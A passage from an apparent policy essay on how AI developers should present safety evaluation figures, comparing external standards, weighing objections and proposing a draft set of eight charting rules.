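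| Liability | Probably misses it | Probably misses it | Probably misses it |
| Submission of data | Protects the regulator but not the audience | Protects the regulator | Works only with unfiltered results |

Rules set outside the company are hard to apply to the GPT-5 slide because it appeared in a livestream. STREAM covers model reports, and a regulator's template would normally cover official filings. A house style can apply to everything the company publishes, but it needs more than a rule about proportion, because the slide had a wrong number printed on correctly drawn bars.

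To help catch errors like the reversed caption, an extended standard could require a note saying whether high or low scores are better. A grader comparing the note with the text would probably have noticed the contradiction. If a template had a fixed column for failures, whoever filled it in would have had to convert an honesty rate of 80% into a dishonesty rate of 20%. They could still have typed 80%, but the column would have given them a reason to check. A regulator with the graded answers could have counted the dishonest ones itself.

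STREAM already comes close to covering the filtered prompts, because it gives full credit on test cases only if developers explain how they chose a subset. The rule would cover Anthropic's chart if it extended beyond chemistry and biology and required the explanation to appear on the figure. Submitting data would help only if the developer also sent results on prompts it had not filtered.

Liability works poorly in all three cases. None of the figures clearly concerned catastrophic risk as California defines it. Two of them made the developer's newest model look worse than it was, and Anthropic had disclosed its filter in the text. The threat of a lawsuit may deter deliberate distortion, which the other options are less suited to punish, but it may also make developers say less. In a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader argued that the ban gives companies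 a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. California's duty to publish assessment results limits this effect, but a cautious lawyer might still replace a helpful chart with a bare table.

The AI Office already has part of what it would need to draw its own charts. Under the European Commission's Code, it can ask for more samples of inputs and outputs, and for detailed descriptions of evaluations and their results, which signatories keep for at least ten years. The Code does not require a common format for the result of every test case, so staff would have to rebuild each developer's data before comparing companies.

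### Four objections

Rigid rules would make some figures worse, as the European fund template would if developers used it for rare failures. The Code already lets a signatory depart from a listed security measure if it achieves the same aim in another way and justifies the alternative in its Model Report. Chart rules could allow similar exceptions. Developers might then paste the same justification under every figure, so each justification should be specific to its figure, and the developer should also supply the standard version whenever it can.

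A developer might also object that the rules would delay releases. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own examples and found that many STREAM criteria could be met in a few sentences. Checking a bar against its data takes less time than that. Running an old model on a new test, or repeating a trial with human participants, can take much longer. A developer that cannot finish in time could leave a visible gap in the figure and give a date for the missing result. STREAM also requires developers to state how long they had to interpret the results before release, which would help a board judge how carefully they had examined them.

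Confidentiality is a weak objection to most of these rules, because where an axis starts is not a trade secret. Developers may have trade secrets in how they prompt a model to bring out its abilities. The Code protects such secrets by letting developers remove sensitive commercial information from the public summary, while the AI Office receives the full report except where national security law requires redactions. California allows redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, according to ZwillGen, a law firm. Developers should not need to redact trade secrets from reports to their own boards.

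A stronger objection is that publishing some details could be dangerous. A breakdown by category could show attackers which safeguard is weakest, and an example question could help someone make a weapon. STREAM lets developers withhold such details from the public if they give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The public version of a safety figure could show the overall failure rate, with a note that the developer has withheld the breakdown. The version for the board and the regulator would name the worst category.

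### A draft set of rules

The draft below draws on the experiments, standards and faults described so far and is not an existing proposal. It covers safety figures in system cards, Model Reports, launch material and board papers, as well as comparisons of safety results in prose.

| Rule | Explain any departure |
|---|---|
| 1. Plot the outcome that matters to the decision, usually failures, and print on the figure whether high values are good or bad. | If a score has no clear good or bad direction, explain what high and low values mean. |
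| 2. Start bars at zero and draw them in proportion. Points and lines may use a narrower range. | Justify the range by the smallest difference that would affect the decision. |
| 3. Use a linear scale. | If the decision depends on ratios or growth, use a logarithmic scale, label it in ordinary units and print the expected number of failures where relevant. |
| 4. Print the number of test cases and runs, and draw a labelled 95% interval. State whether it covers only these tasks or similar ones too. | If no interval is possible, explain why and name the errors most likely to change the result. |
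| 5. Show the worst category and the range beside any average. | If the breakdown is hazardous, say so and name the independent body that has seen it. |
| 6. State on the figure how the developer chose the test cases, whether safeguards were on and how the models' tests differed. | Withhold only secret or hazardous details, and name the independent body that has checked them. |
| 7. Keep the tests, categories and axis ranges the same from one release to the next. | Explain the change and run at least one older model on both versions, or leave a visible gap. |
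| 8. Have someone who did not make the figure check every number, label and caption against the data. Log later corrections with the old value, the new value, the date and the reason. | None allowed. |

The check in rule 8 should catch the GPT-5 slide and the reversed captions, and rule 6 covers the filtered prompts. An outsider can tell from the figure alone whether a developer followed the rules on bars, labels and intervals. The rules on selection and categories are harder to enforce, because a developer could describe its choices incompletely and only someone with the data would know. The draft also leaves developers free to choose a test that measures the wrong thing.

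A regulator or a standards body could learn from how developers depart from the rules. A rule probably needs changing if most developers depart from it for the same reason. If one developer departs from it far more often than the others, someone should ask to see the data behind its figures.
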